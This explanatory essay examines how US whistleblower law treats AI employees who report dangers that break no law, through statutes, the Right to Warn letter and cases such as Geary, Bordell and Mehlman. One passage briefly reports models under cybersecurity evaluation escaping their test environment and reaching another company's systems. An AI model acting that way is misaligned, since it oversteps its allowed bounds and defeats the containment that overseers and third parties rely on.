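# Protecting disclosures of AI risks when no law has been broken

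## What happens when an AI employee reports a danger that is legal

A whistleblower is a worker who discloses wrongdoing or danger at an organisation, either internally or to an outside body such as a regulator. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers for a protected disclosure, which is a report that meets certain conditions on its content, recipient and basis. For people who build AI, the most important condition is the trigger, meaning what the report must be about. Most American whistleblower statutes have a violation trigger, which requires the report to concern a breach of a law, rule or regulation. A smaller number have a danger trigger, which a sufficiently serious danger meets even if no one has broken a law.

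The gap between what is dangerous and what is illegal is large in AI because frontier developers, the companies that train the most compute-intensive models, can do things that alarm their own safety staff without breaking any rule. A company might learn from its own tests that a model gives real help to a would-be attacker and still release it legally. An employee who gives those test results to the authorities may have no statutory protection against being fired.

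### At-will employment and the parts of a retaliation claim

Under the default rule of at-will employment in the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has written this rule into law. Under *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), as published by Justia, a job with no fixed term "may be terminated at the will of either party on notice to the other". The rule has exceptions, and *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, from the state chamber of commerce, CalChamber, warns employers that at-will status alone will not protect them against most retaliation suits.

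A dismissed whistleblower has to find a specific law that forbids firing her for the reason her employer did. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead legislated industry by industry, with one act for railway workers and another for people who process food, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, counted about 60 such federal laws in 2024, none of them about AI, in TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*.

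The statutes differ, but claims under them have much the same parts. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, investigates complaints under 25 of these laws and always looks for protected activity, the employer's knowledge of it, an adverse action, and a connection between the activity and the action. The protected activity is usually a disclosure, which must meet the statute's trigger and be made to someone the statute recognises. Permitted recipients can include the employer, a labour union, a fire department, Congress or the president, according to Safety+Health's *Determining a case*, but each statute has its own list, which may or may not include journalists.

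An adverse act, such as dismissal or demotion, is normally easy to show. It is harder to show that the worker's report led to it, because employers seldom admit to retaliating. Somebody who took part in the decision, or influenced it, must have known or suspected that the worker had made a report, though OSHA can sometimes infer this from the circumstances. California's standard of proof for the employee is fairly low. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), the California Supreme Court explained that she need only show that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if it was not the only factor or the main one. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

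In January 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the episode to show that retaliation is almost impossible to prove. The public facts, including the timing, are consistent with both retaliation and OpenAI's explanation.

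A worker who wins can get her job back, along with lost earnings and benefits, or money in place of them. A few statutes also offer financial rewards for valuable information.

The contributing-factor test and the heavy burden on the employer's defence are generous to workers, but they apply only if the statute covers what the worker reported. If it does not, an employer could admit in court that it fired her for going to the authorities and still not be liable under that statute.

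An employee who reports a legal danger may be protected by the public-policy exception, a rule made by judges under which a dismissal is wrongful if it offends a clearly established public policy. Kohn told TechTarget that about 45 states have some version of it, and that it should cover an AI developer's employee who has a valid concern about a catastrophic impact, without requiring proof of a violation. In the same article, Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, said such an employee would have little federal protection unless she could fit her concern under an existing statute, for instance by reporting that the company had lied to investors about the risks of its products. The two views do not quite contradict each other, since Kohn was talking about state courts and Rapp about federal statutes. Oddly, the employee in Rapp's example would be protected for reporting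 the fraud on investors but not for reporting the danger the company had lied about.

LawAI is more cautious than Kohn about the state-court route, because the outcome depends so much on how a court reads the facts that even a good lawyer often cannot predict whether the exception will apply. That seems right, and it is a serious weakness, because an employee has to decide whether to speak before any judge has looked at her case.

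### Why so few AI dangers involve a violation

American law places few limits on the capabilities of frontier models. The main federal measure of 2026, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give government agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order states expressly that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit (Mondaq, *AI: The Washington Report*, 2026). State law has moved further, but mostly on procedure. Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring annual independent audits of frontier models, but a company that holds the audit and then releases a dangerous model may well not break that rule.

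Some proposals would set firmer limits. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two bills that members of Congress introduced that month, one to set up a framework for testing models before deployment and one to make developers keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. In November, a business leaders' group was still calling for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

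There has been one exception. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic, another frontier developer, withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. While such an order is in force, an employee of the company it binds can report a violation of it. An employee with the same concern about the same models before the order, or after its withdrawal, could not have cited it.

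Timing also matters because a warning may be needed before any law is broken. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had spotted the risk in advance and told a government body, and they conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. The law generally forbids breaking into another company's computers, but it is much less clear that it forbids planning an evaluation with weak containment. The violation, if there was one, therefore came after the point when her warning could have helped.

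### The "Right to Warn" letter and Kokotajlo's refusal

AI employees brought this gap to public attention on 4 June 2024 with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen people signed it, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

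The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. Without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people able to hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help "because they focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

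They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with an employee's vested financial benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may also speak to the public so long as they protect trade secrets;
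- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories qualified their last request by accepting that employees should try an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to stay free to go to the public.

The letter addresses its requests to companies rather than legislators, and none of the requests depends on a breach of law. They cover "risk-related" concerns, but the letter does not specify how likely or how grave a risk must be, or what grounds an employee needs for believing in it. A voluntary promise can leave these questions open, but a statute that exposes employers to lawsuits has to settle them. Much of the difficulty of protecting warnings about lawful dangers lies in deciding where to set these thresholds.

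OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for staff. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, credits the affair with influencing later legislation, including California's SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA). SB 53 is now in force, while the AWPA was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

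Kokotajlo's case had started the public argument a few weeks before the letter. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast the progress of AI, and came to believe the company was moving too fast. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald.

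OpenAI's exit paperwork included a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed breached it, according to a Vox report quoted in Willison (2024). Departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. He valued his equity at roughly $1.7 million and, in a LessWrong discussion, *simeon_c's Shortform*, estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote there that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

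Vox published its investigation on 17 May 2024. OpenAI then said that it had never taken back vested equity and never would. It also said it would drop the clause and release former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox soon afterwards suggested he had known, since he and other senior executives had signed papers containing it.

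Kokotajlo's case shows how much an employer could put at stake before anyone had spoken, and that press coverage, not a legal remedy, made OpenAI back down. It is a limited test of whistleblower law because nobody dismissed him, and the pressure on him came through a contract rather than his job. He gave up money for the freedom to speak later, so there was no particular disclosure for a court to assess. He did afterwards make at least one specific allegation, that in 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had tested an unreleased OpenAI model in India without approval from a safety board the two companies ran together. Microsoft denied it and said the tests used no OpenAI models. Even if Kokotajlo was right, skipping a board that the two companies had set up themselves is not obviously illegal.

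### A test case

The following hypothetical case gives a more exact set of facts for comparing legal tests. It adapts an example from LawAI, in which a laboratory finds that its model can give extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks.

A safety tester works in California for a frontier developer. She finds that, with some effort, a user could bypass the safeguards of a model due for release and get substantial help with an attack using conventional explosives. She estimates a 1% chance that the release will lead to such an attack within a year, and expects that the attack would kill between 20 and 200 people. No law forbids the release. The company's published safety framework, which sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, does not cover this hazard. She tells her managers and then the state attorney general,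 and the company fires her.

The laboratory in LawAI's example also misleads the public about its test results. The tester's employer does not, because a false statement might itself break the law, and this example is about a danger that is legal. The figures are meant to make the case difficult. They give an expected toll of between 0.2 and 2 deaths in the year, which sounds small, but an attack would kill many people. If her estimate is exactly right, there is a 99% chance that the year will pass without an attack, so her warning will probably look like a false alarm by the time anyone judges it.

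The employee has most of the elements of a retaliation claim, but she cannot point to a law that the company has broken. California's general whistleblower statute accepts both managers and government agencies as recipients of reports, her dismissal is plainly an adverse act, and the causal link exists if she was dismissed because of her reports.

The tester's results could well be trade secrets, and wrongfully disclosing a trade secret can lead to a lawsuit or even a prosecution. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The tester suspects no violation, so she could be sued or prosecuted as well as fired, depending on how much she told the attorney general.

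## Why most whistleblower laws require a violation of law

Like the trade-secret immunity, California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, does not protect the tester, because it protects people who report violations and she has none to report. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) described the statute as the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. The paper was written before SB 53 became law, but section 1102.5 still covers many more workers and kinds of wrongdoing than SB 53 does.

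### California's section 1102.5

In the text FindLaw publishes, the main prohibition, subdivision (b), forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or to a public body holding an inquiry. She must have "reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation" of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. She is protected even if reporting is part of her job, which helps people whose work is to find faults in models. The employer also may not retaliate because it believes she has made a report or may make one.

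Subdivision (a) also bans company policies that would stop employees from making such reports, and (c) protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would result in a violation. Subdivision (d) covers protected acts in a previous job, and (h) forbids punishing an employee for a relative's report. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. But (g) exempts an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, so even someone with a clear violation to report has to be careful about what she includes.

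The words "reasonable cause to believe" allow for mistakes, so an employee who wrongly but reasonably thinks that a regulation forbids a release is protected when she reports it. A colleague who correctly understands that nothing forbids the release is not protected. The tester is in the colleague's position, and a lawyer advising her before she spoke would have had good reason to look for any law that the release might break.

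CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a workplace notice from a California state university, also lists as protected any report of unsafe working conditions or practices that affect employees' own safety or health. That would cover a tester who handled explosives at work, but it does not obviously cover a tester who fears that an explosion will harm people outside the workplace.

California legislators have widened the statute over time, but a report must still concern a violation. A 2005 version published by Justia protected only reports to government or law enforcement about violations of state or federal law. The legislature later extended protection to internal reports and to reports about violations of local rules.

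### Federal laws for particular industries

Federal statutes are narrower, because each covers one industry or one list of laws. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists aviation, food safety, environmental protection, nuclear power and mining among the fields with their own statutes. A few of these laws protect reports of danger even when no law has been broken. Railway workers, for example, may report "hazardous safety or security conditions" (Bullock and Arnold), but AI workers have no equivalent protection.

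The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals, is an example of the more common type. It protects employees who tell a supervisor or the government about suspected violations of federal securities law or Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, or about shareholder, bank, mail or wire fraud. As Wilson and colleagues describe it, the act deals with financial wrongdoing at publicly traded companies, and at the time of their writing many AI companies were privately held.

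An AI employee who wants to use the securities laws therefore has to turn a safety concern into a financial one. OpenAI employees tried this in a July 2024 complaint under SEC rules and the Dodd-Frank Act, a later law that also protects people who report financial misconduct. They objected to the company's restrictive contracts and, according to Wilson and colleagues, also alleged that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. The complaint was still unresolved a year later. Wilson and colleagues point out that if a company built very dangerous models but promised nothing about safety, its employees would have no fraud to report.

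### Arguments for requiring a violation

The first argument for requiring a violation of law is that it tells employers in advance which reports are protected. An employer can look up the laws that apply to it and train managers to recognise a report that someone has broken one, but there is no similar list of dangers. The Business Council, which lobbies for employers in New York, made this argument against a bill to loosen the state's whistleblower statute. It wanted "a firm standard" and objected that protecting a worker's reasonable belief in illegality would be "fuzzy". The bill still required the worker to believe that something illegal had happened, so the Council would presumably have objected even more to protecting reports of danger alone.

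But a violation is a clear standard only where the law is settled. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music file-sharing service whose legality was unclear when it started in 1999. By the time the courts had decided, other sites were using slightly different technology, which lower courts found legal until the Supreme Court reversed them in 2005. AI could easily produce longer periods of doubt. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company releasing a model that its own evaluators think could carry out devastating cyberattacks. After a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction under some broad criminal statute, but beforehand it is highly uncertain whether the company is breaking the law. In that case, a law that protects only reports of violations gives the employer hardly more notice than one that protects reports of danger, and it gives the employee less, since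 she probably understands the danger better than the law.

Another argument is that courts should not second-guess business decisions. A judge can compare a company's conduct with a rule, but deciding whether a product is too dangerous requires weighing its benefits against risks the judge may not understand. The Business Council complained in another memo that employers would face a lawsuit every time an employee wanted a court to judge her belief. In *Bordell v. General Electric Co.*, the first ruling in a nuclear worker's case, Brown (1990) feared that a state judge or jury would end up "determining safety standards of a nuclear facility".

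Brown was discussing a statute that required a violation as well as a danger, so requiring a violation does not keep courts out of technical disputes. Still, this argument seems strongest when the technology is new. In a radiation case, a court can at least use a limit that a regulator has set. There may be no official limit on how much help an AI model can give an attacker, and then the judge has to assess the worker's fear without one.

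Another argument for requiring a violation is democratic. The requirement lets elected legislators and the agencies they empower decide what is wrong, and it gives an employee who dislikes a lawful policy no special job security for opposing it. This argument is reasonable where legislators have considered a practice and chosen to allow it. It is much weaker where they have never heard of the practice, and with AI they may not hear of it unless an employee tells them. Protecting the employee's report also leaves the decision with legislators. Bullock and Arnold stress that the AWPA, the federal bill, puts no affirmative obligations on companies. Under such a law, a company could still release its model but could not fire the person who told the government about it.

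Finally, the requirement limits how much confidential information leaves the company. Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. They would restrict who may receive a report, and the AWPA protects warnings of danger only if they go to appropriate officials or to people inside the company. Wilson and colleagues add that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret, even if the method that produced it is. They also rely on the federal trade-secret immunity, which would not help the tester. Restricting who may receive a report protects secrets better than restricting what it may be about, because a report of a crime can contain as many secrets as a report of a danger that breaks no law.

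### New York's old law and Frank Bordell

In New York, three bills that would have protected a worker's reasonable belief failed before the legislature passed section 740 of the Labor Law in 1984. The text in force until January 2022, printed in Thomson Reuters' *Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021), protected a worker who reported a practice that broke the law, "which violation creates and presents a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. In 2006 legislators added health care fraud as an alternative, but otherwise a worker still needed both a violation and a danger. A later section discusses the meaning of "substantial and specific danger".

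A worker who reported a danger could lose under section 740 if no rule had been broken, and so could one who reported a violation that did not endanger public health or safety. In one case, a woman said her employer had dismissed her for objecting to fraudulent billing of New York City. The New York Court of Appeals (1990), the state's highest court, held that section 740 did not protect her because that kind of fraud posed no such danger.

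Frank Bordell was a health physicist at the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory in Niskayuna, which the federal government owned and General Electric (GE) ran. His job included measuring employees' exposure to radiation. In early 1987 GE acquired software for calculating exposure, and it appeared to show higher levels than the earlier manual calculations. Bordell drafted seven reports and recommended corrective action. He told his superiors that as many as seven employees might have received enough radiation for the Department of Energy's mandatory reporting rules to apply. Their response did not satisfy him, so he told the department himself. GE suspended him three weeks later and fired him eight days after that, in March 1988.

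Bordell first sought protection under the federal law for nuclear whistleblowers. The Department of Labor told him that the law did not cover him because he worked for a contractor and not for the government. He then sued under section 740. Brown dismissed that claim in 1990, ruling that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but the case continued. By 1995 the issue was whether Bordell had to prove that GE had broken a rule.

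Bordell conceded that GE had committed no actual violation. His figures were preliminary, and he alleged that GE had stopped him from doing work that might have confirmed them. Writing for the intermediate appeal court in *Frank L. Bordell v. General Electric Company*, Mercure (1995) agreed that a reasonable-belief test would serve the statute's purpose better, but ruled against Bordell because the legislature had deliberately rejected that test. Besides the three failed bills, he noted that in 1986 legislators had extended protection to public employees with a reasonable belief but had not done the same for private employees.

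Bordell also argued that GE had broken a rule by firing him, because a Department of Energy order forbade contractors to punish employees for honest complaints. Mercure called this circular, since Bordell's report could not have been about his own dismissal. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the result without dissent in *Bordell v. Gen. Elec. Co.* (1996).

The ruling put the risk of error on the worker, who is least able to check whether a law was broken. She usually sees only one part of an operation, and her employer can deny her access to the rest. In 2014, the Court of Appeals made it easier to begin a case by deciding that a worker's complaint need not name the law that her employer had broken (New York Appellate Digest, 2014), but she still had to prove the violation.

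### The 2022 amendment and the early rulings

Covid-19 brought the dispute back to the legislature. In *Testimony of Miriam F. Clark for National Employment Lawyers Association/New York*, Clark told legislators that a hospital could lawfully fire janitors who raised concerns about a lack of gloves and masks. There were very few regulations on workplace safety in the pandemic, so a worker who complained usually had no violation to point to. The virus had spread faster than officials could write rules, which is roughly the problem that employees of AI companies describe. Clark proposed changing "and" to "or", so that either a violation or a danger would be enough, and protecting workers who reasonably believed that either existed.

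The legislature did both. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2021, according to Safety+Health's *New York expands whistleblower protections for private-sector employees*. The marked-up text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law, in relation to retaliatory actions* (2021), shows these main changes:

| | Until 25 January 2022 | Since 26 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
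| Subject of the report | A violation that also creates a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; or health care fraud | A violation; or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Standard | Actual violation | Reasonable belief |
| Workers covered | Employees | Also former employees and independent contractors |
| Time limit for suing | One year | Two years |
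| Jury trial | No express right | Yes |
| Penalties beyond lost pay and costs | None in most cases | Up to $10,000, plus punitive damages for wilful, malicious or wanton violations |

Under the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, a worker must still try to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem before going to a public body. The law now lifts that duty in some situations, including when there is an imminent and serious danger to the public.

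No count of section 740 claims before and after the change seems to be readily available, so nobody can say with confidence whether the surge in lawsuits the Business Council feared has occurred. Clark had called the old statute "virtually dormant for decades", so even a large percentage increase might not amount to many cases. The remaining evidence is a small number of rulings, most from early stages of litigation.

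Some of the best evidence comes from a disagreement about whether the amendment applies to older cases, because it shows both tests applied to similar disputes. In *Spiegel v. 226 Realty LLC* (2024), a New York Appellate Division case, a hotel worker had complained about open windows without safety bars, a fire exit blocked by flammable materials and construction without permits. He would have lost under the old test because he had not proved an actual violation, but the court applied the new one and revived his claim. *A Look Back on the Retroactivity of New York's Amended Whistleblower Protection* (Trafimow and Nemon, 2025) contrasts this with a March 2025 federal ruling that applied the old test to a worker who had reported problems with pandemic business loans. She lost because the loans posed no risk to public health or safety.

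Employees have had more difficulty relying on the new danger trigger. *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (Goetz, 2025), a Manhattan trial court decision, concerned an employee fired about two weeks after she complained that her visibly ill manager was working unmasked among colleagues. The court read the amended statute as offering two separate routes to protection, and she failed on both. Neither the company's own health policy nor public health guidelines counted as a "law, rule or regulation", and the danger was too speculative. The court distinguished an appeal ruling that had accepted a similar danger early in the pandemic, before there were vaccines.

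Goetz also found that the legislature had acted mainly to protect reports of illegal conduct that does not threaten health, such as tax evasion, and to stop requiring proof of an actual violation. Neither purpose concerns dangers from lawful conduct. He saw no sign that legislators had meant to expand what counts as a threat to public health and safety, and he relied on cases from before the amendment to decide what counts as one. Courts may therefore read New York's danger trigger more narrowly than its text suggests, although this is one trial judge's view.

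Workers who report suspected illegality have done better. In *Azhar v BlackRock Inc*, Goetz (2026) allowed a claim to proceed from a man who had told his supervisor about an undisclosed conflict of interest in awarding a contract. BlackRock, an asset manager, argued that the contract was lawful and that it was unreasonable to think otherwise. Goetz replied that the worker no longer had to show an actual violation, and that BlackRock could dispute the reasonableness of his belief later in the case. In May 2026 another court refused to dismiss a claim that followed a complaint that a female employee's drink had been spiked, according to Pospis Law's *NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim, Based on Termination Following Complaint* (2026).

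These cases partly support the Business Council's prediction. Courts have to judge employees' beliefs, and an employer may have to litigate much of a lawsuit before a court rules on whether a belief was reasonable. But *Cueto* ended at the first stage, so the Council's phrase "no limits" was an exaggeration. Four years after the amendment took effect, the New York Supreme Court still described section 740 in terms of the old test, which required both a violation and a danger (*Arnold v. Metro-North Commuter Railroad Company*, 2026).

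If the tester had worked in New York, she could have sued without naming any law that the release would break. The attorney general counts as a public body, and the tester had told her managers first, though the company might argue that she gave it too little time to respond. Her case would depend on whether a court considered a 1% chance of a deadly attack a substantial and specific danger or, as in *Cueto*, speculation.

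## Engineers who warned of dangerous but lawful designs

The tester could also sue under the public-policy exception to at-will employment, which does not require a whistleblower statute. A steel pipe salesman made an early attempt to use this exception for a safety warning.

### George Geary and the public-policy exception

George Geary joined United States Steel in 1953 and sold pipe to the oil and gas industry. He believed that the company had not adequately tested a new casing for use under high pressure, and that the casing was a serious danger to anyone who used it. His superiors told him to "follow directions". He agreed, but kept objecting and took the matter to a vice-president. By his account, the company then re-evaluated the casing and withdrew it from the market. In July 1967 the company fired him without notice.

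Geary had no rule to cite, but he suggested that further sales might have exposed the company to criminal and civil liability. In *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974), the majority of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania called this speculation, and he lost by four votes to three. U.S. Steel had asked for dismissal before trial, so the judges had to assume that everything he alleged was true, including the withdrawal of the casing.

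The majority accepted that a dismissal could sometimes be wrongful. They discussed two workers who had won their cases, one in California who had refused to commit perjury and one in Indiana who had claimed compensation for an injury, and thought the public policy in both cases was "clear and compelling". Geary had no claim because his dismissal violated no "clear mandate of public policy" and his own complaint showed a legitimate reason for it. He had gone over his superiors' heads and "made a nuisance of himself", and the company was entitled to keep order. His good intentions did not help, since most dismissed employees could claim the same.

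Justice Roberts argued in dissent that the state had a public policy of preventing injuries from defective products, since courts already compensated the people hurt by them. He also pointed out that employees have a legal duty to tell their employers about matters relevant to their work, and that U.S. Steel could therefore have fired Geary for keeping quiet.

The judges disagreed about how specific a public policy must be. Roberts thought the general aim of preventing injuries was enough, whereas the majority wanted a policy that clearly condemned what the employer had done. An employee of an AI company would face the same difficulty, because there is an obvious public policy against terrorist attacks but very little law on what a developer must do to prevent them before it releases a model.

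The majority left room for claims by technical staff, writing that an employer's power to dismiss is especially open to abuse when an employee must use "independent, expert judgment in matters of product safety". Geary claimed no such expertise. The tester's job consists almost entirely of such judgment, so she would have a better case than he did. But the remark was not part of the ruling and would not supply the missing mandate.

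California, her own state, has kept the exception close to written law. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania noted in 1974 that California courts had limited it to policies the legislature had explicitly declared. California's highest court later extended it to policies found in safety regulations in *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), a case about an inspector who had objected to the shipment of defective aircraft parts. Kohn's view that the exception should protect warnings like hers therefore looks optimistic for California.

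### The BART engineers and the IEEE's brief

In March 1972, while Geary's appeal was pending, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) fired three engineers who had raised concerns about the automatic train control system for the railway it was about to open around San Francisco. Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee believed that the system was badly engineered and that BART was not making its contractor test it properly. Their managers did little, so they took their concerns to a member of the board, but the board backed the managers. That October, a faulty component in the control system made a train speed up when it should have slowed down. The train ran off the end of the track at Fremont station, injuring several people.

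The engineers sued even though they had warned of poor engineering rather than an offence, and California would not enact section 1102.5 until 1984. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional society in their field, filed a friend-of-the-court brief. The IEEE argued that every engineer's employment contract contains an implied term that the engineer will protect public safety, as the profession's code of ethics requires, and that an employer who fires an engineer for doing so breaks the contract.

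This argument avoided the problem that defeated Geary, because the duty to protect the public would come from the contract and the engineers would not have to point to a public policy in legislation. No court ruled on it. The engineers settled in 1975, reportedly for $75,000 in total. They did so partly because they had at first denied to their managers that they were behind the complaint, and they feared this would hurt them at trial.

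### Myron Mehlman and New Jersey's statute

New Jersey has gone further than most states. Its 1986 Conscientious Employee Protection Act (CEPA) forbids retaliation against employees who object to, or refuse to take part in, practices they reasonably believe break the law. It also protects objections to practices they reasonably believe are "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety, welfare or the environment. The leading case on that clause is *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 1998).

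In September 1989 Myron Mehlman, Mobil's director of toxicology, gave a talk in Tokyo to managers of the company's Japanese subsidiary about the health hazards of gasoline. One manager interrupted to say that the subsidiary's regular gasoline contained 5.7% or 5.8% benzene, a cause of leukaemia, and not the 2.5% to 3.5% that a slide showed for Japan. Mehlman said that this was far too high. By his account, the manager replied that fixing the refinery would cost several hundred million dollars. Mehlman told the managers to reduce the benzene or stop selling the gasoline.

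No Japanese law expressly prohibited the sale. Mobil suspended Mehlman the day after he got home and dismissed him in November, saying he had used company staff, postage and equipment for his wife's publishing business. He admitted some of this but said a previous supervisor had approved it. Mobil's witnesses said the allegations had reached the company about a week before the Tokyo talk, and the managers who removed him denied knowing what he had said there. The jury did not believe them and awarded Mehlman about $3.4 million in compensation and $3.5 million in punitive damages. The trial judge overturned the CEPA verdict because he could find no clear mandate of public policy, but an appeal court restored it.

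The Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the award by four votes to two. The majority relied mainly on a Japanese Petroleum Association guideline that limited benzene in gasoline to less than 5%. Mobil's subsidiary belonged to the association, an industry body. The guideline was voluntary, but Mobil's lawyer had told the trial court that no member would violate it. The majority concluded that the guideline had much the same practical effect as a government regulation and reflected a scientific consensus that nobody at the trial had disputed. They also cited a Japanese limit on benzene in drinking water and American rules on labelling and workplace exposure.

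Mehlman did not need to be thinking of any of these sources of public policy when he spoke. The court required an objectively reasonable belief that the practice was illegal, fraudulent or harmful to the public, and a substantial likelihood that the practice was incompatible with a recognised source of public policy. The majority wrote that CEPA was not meant "to make lawyers out of conscientious employees". It did not matter that the people at risk lived in Japan, or that Mehlman had complained only inside the company.

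CEPA's public-policy clause therefore falls between a violation trigger and a danger trigger. The employee does not have to identify a law the employer has broken, but the danger must conflict with a standard that a judge will recognise. Justice O'Hern, in dissent, thought the majority had stretched the clause too far. An agreement among oil companies might establish company policy, he wrote, but not the public policy of New Jersey, the United States or Japan. American companies had themselves sold gasoline with up to 5% benzene until the early 1990s. He also accused the majority of hindsight because it had cited limits that governments imposed only after Mehlman's dismissal. He thought that, at most, a policy of reducing benzene was emerging in 1989.

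O'Hern has a point about the later limits, but the guideline already existed when Mehlman spoke. It also helped Mehlman that Mobil disputed the facts. The company said its gasoline had never exceeded 5% benzene, and its witnesses acknowledged that selling gasoline above that level would have been impermissible. Mehlman thus had a numerical limit that his employer accepted, while Geary had only his own opinion that the casing needed more testing.

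If the tester worked in New Jersey, she would be closer to Geary's position. Her employer's safety framework does not cover conventional explosives, and the laws against terrorism and the misuse of explosives do not specify how much help from a model is too much. To protect her, a court would have to accept those laws as a mandate against a release that they do not mention. CEPA's separate clause on disclosures to public bodies refers to violations of law and to fraud, so the company might also claim that it fired her for going to the attorney general and not for objecting to her managers.

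### Whether a code of ethics counts as public policy

A professional code could in principle supply the missing standard. New Jersey's highest court said in *Pierce v. Ortho* (1980), a case about a doctor who refused to continue research on a drug, that such a code may express public policy "in certain instances". In *Mehlman*, it again listed codes of ethics among the possible sources of public policy.

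Professional codes have rarely been enough to win a case on their own. The Supreme Court of New Jersey mentions a pharmacist who objected to closing his counter on 4 July and won partly because of the American Pharmaceutical Association's code, but a state statute and regulations also supported him. The trial judge in Mehlman's case excluded the Society of Toxicology's code from evidence, though he let Mehlman's lawyer argue that it required members to communicate health and safety information promptly. The majority did not rely on the code in finding a clear mandate of public policy. In *Hitesman v. Bridgeway* (2014), the state Supreme Court rejected the claim of a nurse who had reported infections at a nursing home, because the American Nurses Association's code set no standard for how his employer should control them.

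That ruling shows a general weakness in relying on professional codes. They govern how professionals behave, whereas a retaliation claim usually has to show that the employer did something wrong. Most engineering codes require members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, and some tell them to notify an appropriate authority if someone overrules their judgement and endangers life. An engineer can cite such a rule to explain why she spoke, but it does not set a technical standard for her employer, such as how much testing a train control system needs.

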